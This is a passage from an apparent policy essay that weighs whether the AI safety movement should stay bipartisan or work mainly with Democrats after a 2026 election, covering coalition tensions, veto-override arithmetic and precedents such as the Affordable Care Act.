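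Keeping to one cause is difficult in a broad coalition because allies expect help with their own causes. The advertisements against Lori Trahan, for example, invoked school shootings, which have little to do with loss of control over AI. A group that refused to run such advertisements might have kept its message clearer but lost some partners.

If an evaluator never enters public arguments, other people have to answer false claims about it, and they may be advocates whose support makes it look less neutral. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing its funding, contracts and corrections in a standard form, so that a reporter or a sceptical Republican aide can check an accusation without calling an advocacy group.

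Different organisations could use different methods. Evaluators could stay out of campaigns while conservative and progressive advocates make their own cases. Leicht recommends something close to this, and it would avoid several of these conflicts. But critics have been willing to treat the whole field as one network, so one group's carelessness can still harm the others.

### Arguments against staying bipartisan

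Some people in the movement think the parties will split over AI safety whatever safety groups do. Rules for companies and cooperation with other countries resemble policies the left already wants, and the industry has the money and motive to point this out. President Biden's order on AI drew Republican opposition even though much of the order was technical. The partisan split over climate policy also gives this view some support. But partisan splits vary in depth, and voters in both parties still support some limits on guns after decades of fighting about them. Delaying a split by even two years would be valuable if Congress passed an AI safety law in that time.

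Others object to pretending to share conservatives' politics. The EA Forum's *Political polarization* listing includes an October 2025 post on preventing AI safety from becoming politicised and a March 2026 post asking why anti-fascism was not a bigger topic at effective altruist events. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that the most effective thing the movement could do is find a way to stop Trump. Someone who believes this but writes patriotic advertisements for conservatives is being insincere, and readers may well notice. It is better to support real conservatives and let them speak in their own way. A progressive researcher can explain why a test matters to national security without claiming to admire the president.

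A reply to the essay about the asteroid goes further, arguing that safety advocates who avoided the left were more willing to join AI companies, where they helped speed up the race they feared. As part of the left, it argues, they would have been warier of commercial motives. Another participant answered that much of the left considers AI a scam, which is a poor basis for an alliance against a technology that might be too powerful. Sanders is an exception. The reply's claim is also hard to test, because nobody knows what those advocates would have done under a different political influence.

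Partisan support may not harm a cause. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that a popular position makes the politician who adopts it look better, without making the position look worse. When Sanders criticised a company that sells surveillance cameras, many people on the right agreed with him while saying they disliked him. Trump also retreated on tariffs after intense partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular. On this view, donors should fund groups on both sides without worrying that one will object to the other, since companies routinely give to both parties.

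The point about donors is persuasive, though garrison concedes an exception for people as famous for their politics as George Soros, and opponents are trying to give Moskovitz that reputation. The tariff example is weaker because tariffs quickly affected prices and the stock market, whereas the harm that safety rules are meant to prevent may not be visible until it is too late. Party cues can also make a policy less popular. More Republicans would probably have worried about the speed of AI in late September if Trump had said nothing.

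### Could Democrats pass laws sooner alone?

The Democrats' victory in November made this a practical question. Hashim wrote the next morning that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. In December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Before the election, Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, had told Curi that Republican leaders disagreed with most Americans about AI and that Democrats should step in "boldly".

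Working mainly with one party has advantages. Democrats will control the committees, so they can hold hearings, demand documents and bring bills to a vote. Advocates would not have to weaken a proposal to please Republicans who might oppose it anyway. The one-party strategy is most likely to produce laws quickly in states that Democrats govern, where a bill doesn't need Trump's support. California and New York passed their laws this way.

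Trump could veto a federal safety law backed only by Democrats until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even with 261 House seats, Democrats would need 29 Republicans to reach 290, as well as at least 11 Republicans in the Senate. Abolishing the Senate's 60-vote rule would not change the threshold for overriding a veto. Leading the Future told Curi that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition because a law needs 60 Senate votes. The super PAC has an interest in slowing regulation, but it is right about the number of votes needed.

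Trump has signed environmental legislation when enough of his own party wanted it. In December 2020 he approved a law to phase down powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The law had sponsors in both parties and the support of American manufacturers, and Congress included it in a large spending bill that also contained pandemic relief. An AI safety law might pass in a similar way, but Republican senators would have to insist on it.

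Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over AI too, because many different kinds of Democrats won in November, with little consensus among them. Voters do not clearly prefer Democrats on the issue. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error.

A law that only one party supports can last. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without a Republican vote and survived a repeal attempt in 2017 by one vote in the Senate, partly because millions of people would have lost health insurance. But few voters would notice the repeal of a requirement to test AI models. Companies that had adapted to the requirement might defend it, especially if the alternative were 50 different state laws, but they might also welcome its repeal. A hostile administration could also undermine the requirement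 without repealing it, by depriving the testing office of resources.
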